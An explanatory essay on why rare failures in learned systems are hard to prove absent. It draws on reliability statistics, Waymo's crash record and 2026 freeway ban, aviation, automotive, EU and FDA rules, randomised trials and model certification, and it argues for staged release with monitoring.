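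Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. At that rate, a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail once. These papers were about ordinary software, but the arithmetic uses only counts of failures, so it applies to learned systems too. Like Hoeffding's bound, it holds only if the trials come from the conditions of use.

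Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. Flight software handles perhaps ten inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as using it in flight. If a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, showing that it meets the same standard takes about 16 months. An X-ray classifier is closer to this second case, since a computer can run it on 3,000 stored scans in minutes. Knowing the right answers is harder. If one confirmed diagnosis in 100 is wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail about 30 times in those 3,000 scans, so nobody can use them to show a failure rate below 0.1 percent.

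The problem remains even when engineers fix the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system in which engineers kept correcting faults. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A learned system could have many such faults, each depending on an unusual combination of features.

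For cars, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out the numbers in 2016. They used the rates for American drivers at the time, which per 100 million miles were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes:

| What the test should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
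| The rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the test has a one in five chance of missing a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale.

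### What other evidence can add

Nobody approves an aircraft or a car knowing only how long it has run without failing. People also know who built it, how, and with what precautions. Littlewood and Strigini show how much this can contribute. In the simplest version of their model, earlier confidence counts as though the system had already run for *b* hours without a failure. If it then runs for *t*₀ hours in a test without failing, the chance that it lasts another *t* hours is

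(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)

If there was no confidence in the system before the test, *b* is zero, and a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a million hours after the same test, *b* has to be 999,000, so almost all of the assurance comes from what people believed before the test.

A December 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes a related criticism of Kalra and Paddock. It argues that it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to existing confidence, since no one would develop a car without many precautions. It also accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

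One possible source of that confidence is the developer's record. If all *n* systems produced by a method have succeeded, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 92 percent, which is useful but leaves a chance of failure far above one in a billion. The estimate also assumes that the next system is like the previous ten. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software products, and the similarity view has the same difficulty with inputs.

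Approval can also rest on redundancy, but the failures of two systems are seldom independent, because some inputs are harder than others. If each system fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. Suppose instead that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each system independently fails on a tenth of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each still fails on one input in 1,000 overall, but both fail on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies share weak points.

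According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical systems, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has far more evidence than anyone had in 2016. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had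 about 1,026.

With that many crashes, chance has little effect on the estimate. If the human figure is exactly right, the reduction is between about 79 and 85 percent. The human figure is less certain. It is 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, while Kalra and Paddock's national rate was 0.77 reported injuries per million. The two are not equivalent, since the national rate includes long rural drives and leaves out unreported injuries, but the size of the gap shows how much the estimated reduction depends on which human driving is treated as comparable. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study from July 2026 that also found a large reduction. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

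This is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people on the roads where they have driven. It can't yet show the same for deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even driving that far without a death would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the table.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. Another had appeared to try to get around police who were holding back traffic. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.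 Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country.

The ban does not contradict the 82 percent figure. Suppose one mile in 1,000 runs past road works, and Waymo's cars have ten times as many injury crashes there as human drivers. That would be about ten crashes, which could be among the 185 already counted, and nobody could detect them from the average. Conversely, a few cars in a closure are not enough to conclude that the cars are dangerous overall. Estimating how often they make this mistake would also require knowing how many closures they passed correctly.

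By November, everyone involved knew that road works were a problem. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, the company had accepted restrictions and made corrections, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the problem. Identifying a condition is therefore not enough to make a system handle it. The DMV acted on how the cars behaved, and didn't need to know which features they had relied on.

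### What the rules require in writing

The DMV reduced the cars' operational design domain, the written list of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Such lists are central to several current rules, which differ in how much they require.

The most detailed guidance on machine learning is for aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version in 2024, covering systems that assist a human crew or work alongside it. Applicants have to describe the operational design domain as a set of parameters with ranges. For a camera that finds runways, these might include altitude, light and weather. Applicants then have to show that their data cover the domain, estimate how well performance carries over to unseen data, and test the system's stability. In use, a monitor should check that inputs stay within the listed ranges. A change in an unlisted property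 will not trigger that monitor, so EASA also expects continued safety assessment in service.

Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for road vehicles, developers should define the inputs that a learned component must handle, derive safety requirements for it, manage the data accordingly, and use the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification builds on an earlier standard, ISO 21448, which has a separate category for hazardous situations that nobody has identified. Developers should look for these situations, for instance by driving in varied conditions, until they can argue that few remain. That is difficult to show because rare failures can take a very large amount of testing to detect.

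Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness for their purpose, but it sets no numbers and does not define a range of conditions. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings. Elsewhere the Act limits the provider's initial analysis to known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and relies on monitoring after sale to identify others.

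The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers state the intended patients, users and setting, test on independent data that represent them, and report results for subgroups as well as overall. It also encourages plans for monitoring performance. Separate guidance lets a manufacturer get advance approval for planned changes to a model if it describes the changes, how it will test them, and their possible effects. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

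These texts mostly ask for conditions of use, which are easier to write down than a complete list of relevant features, and none of them demands such a list. Even if a hospital doesn't know what its scanners print on the image, it can state that a classifier will read adults' chest X-rays from certain types of scanner. The published failures showed that a description this broad can be enough to design a test that reveals a fault.

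But a list of conditions specifies what has to appear in the test data, not how the conditions should be combined. Suppose the X-ray developer tests the marker rule on 10,000 scans from the training hospitals:

| Patients | Scans in the test | Scans the marker rule gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a marker | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Ill, without a marker | 250 | 0 |
| Healthy, with a marker | 250 | 0 |
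| Healthy, without a marker | 4,750 | 4,750 |

The test includes both types of scanner and both kinds of patient, so it covers every condition on the list, and the rule scores 95 percent. At the new hospital, each row makes up a quarter of the scans. Half the rule's answers there are wrong, but a monitor would raise no alarm because every scan falls within the listed conditions. Requiring results by subgroup would help only if someone had thought to sort the scans by marker or by scanner.

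### The comparison with drug trials

Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski compare these drugs with learned systems. Following the philosopher Alex London, they note that knowledge about drugs often consists of associations with little theory behind them, and that the mechanism remains obscure. The same is true of deep networks. Medical researchers deal with this by running randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to receive the drug or not, so that the two groups differ systematically only in the treatment. If the treated group does better, the drug probably works, whatever the mechanism.

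In a randomized trial that Ratti and Zuchowski describe, Lång and colleagues (2023) assigned 80,033 women having breast screening to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. In the early results, cancer detection rates were similar in the two groups, and the AI group took much less staff time. An accuracy score for the AI system alone could not have established either result.

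Ratti and Zuchowski do not think the procedure transfers unchanged. Randomised trials are trustworthy for drugs because of long experience with drugs, and they may not work as well for other things with obscure mechanisms. They also stress that a trial establishes only that a molecule helps at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, in certain patients, and that it helps to find the limits beyond which the benefit disappears. They propose collecting equivalent information for a learned system, including its purpose, its intended users, its hardware, the source of its training data, and how its performance was measured. A hospital could then compare its own circumstances with those in which the system worked.

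The X-ray example shows why the boundaries matter. Suppose a trial at the training hospitals randomly assigns half the patients to doctors, who are right 90 percent of the time, and half to the marker rule, which is right 95 percent of the time. The trial is sound, but its result may not hold at hospitals that differ from those in the trial, because randomisation only makes the two groups of patients alike. Drug trials have the same weakness, but it is probably worse for learned systems, because a drug acts on the patient's body, while a classifier's answer can also depend on the scanner, the image-processing software, and how staff assign patients to machines.

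Another, practical difference is that a drug stays the same molecule during a trial that lasts for years, while a developer may replace a model several times in that period. Grote and colleagues cite Genin and Grote (2021), who argue that trials of machine learning raise methodological problems that drug trials do not, and that these may undermine the validity of the results. Trials are still a hospital's best evidence on whether a system helps patients, but a trial of an earlier version in other hospitals is only partial evidence about how the current version will perform in its own.

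### A certificate from the model and its training data

Tests and trials both need data from somewhere like the place of use. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, propose judging a model from its own parameters and its training data. Sharpness measures how much the model's error on the training data can rise if someone changes its parameters slightly. For parameters *w*, training error *L* and changes ε no larger than ρ, it is

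max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(*w* + ε) − *L*(*w*)

Models with low sharpness tend to do better on new data. One suggested reason is that a rule that still works after small changes depends less on the details of particular examples. But a single measurement can miss a model that sits in a small flat region next to steep ones, or one that is sharp only for some of its data. Tan and colleagues therefore apply a series of small changes, each calculated from a random batch of training examples, and measure the sharpness after each. The readings stay stable in a wide flat region and jump in a narrow one.

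This directional sharpness predicted generalisation better than the earlier measures. It also identified models that had memorised their training data or contained a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave), even when test accuracy and ordinary sharpness did not. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can let an outsider check that the result was calculated correctly without revealing the training data. For one image network, the proof took 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours to prove every step of the training.

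Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy, since nobody can certify generalisation directly. They define generalisation for new data from the same distribution as the training data, and they assume that the training data are authentic, so the guarantee does not cover a developer who invents a convenient data set. The assumption of a single distribution matters most for shortcuts. The marker rule is as accurate on fresh scans from the training hospitals as on the original ones, so by this definition it generalises perfectly. A certificate of good generalisation would be correct, but it would give the new hospital no protection. Certificates that cover small changes to the input have a similar limitation.

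### Approval before use, or release in stages

Approval before use works best against common failures. A system that fails in one case in ten has only a 4 percent chance of passing 30 trials without a failure, so a small test in the right setting will almost always reveal the problem before it harms anyone. Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the system and gains from its approval.

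Nobody can give a regulator proof about rare failures before deployment, and people are also hurt while the regulator waits for it. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers covering the same miles would have had about 841 more injury crashes. Kalra and Paddock warned against keeping a useful technology off the road because the data have not yet shown that it is better. Waymo has now driven more than the 161 million miles they calculated would be needed to show a 20 percent improvement in injuries, but it could do so only because regulators let it carry passengers first.

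Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence comes in, with scheduled reviews. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how fast to expand. If a system has run for some time without a serious failure, and nobody has other grounds for confidence, a next stage that doubles its total running time has a 50 percent chance of at least one failure. A stage that adds only a tenth has a 9 percent chance. Expanding in small steps limits how much harm the system can do before people learn of a fault, though it does not make the system safer.

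Staged release exposes people to a risk they may not have agreed to. A passenger chooses to get into a driverless taxi, but a construction worker on the freeway does not choose to share the road with one. The most serious practical objection to staged release is that monitoring works only if failures are visible. Anyone can see a car that has driven into a road closure, but if a classifier wrongly reports that a patient is healthy, the patient goes home, and the hospital may never connect a later illness with the scan.

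Hospitals can partly solve this by checking answers deliberately. Suppose a hospital obtains a confirmed diagnosis for 20 randomly chosen patients in the first week, and keeps the classifier only if it was right for at least 16. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time would fail this check less than 1 percent of the time. The marker rule, which is right half the time at the new hospital, would pass less than 1 percent of the time. The check requires only 20 confirmed diagnoses and no list of features, but it is too small to find a fault that affects one scan in 10,000. To find such a fault, many hospitals would have to pool their results, and somebody would still have to notice the errors.

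Monitoring also has to lead to a repair that works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that running the system for a long time without seeing a new fault seems to be the only way to become confident in the correction. Waymo's corrections after May did not prevent the entries in November. According to KQED, the DMV will keep the restriction until the company demonstrates effective corrective action. If that meant showing, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering one.

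*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and carrying passengers. Much of the evidence will therefore have to come from simulations, closed tracks or other substitutes for driverless cars on California freeways. Someone will have to judge whether a simulated closure resembles a real one in whatever respects the software depends on.
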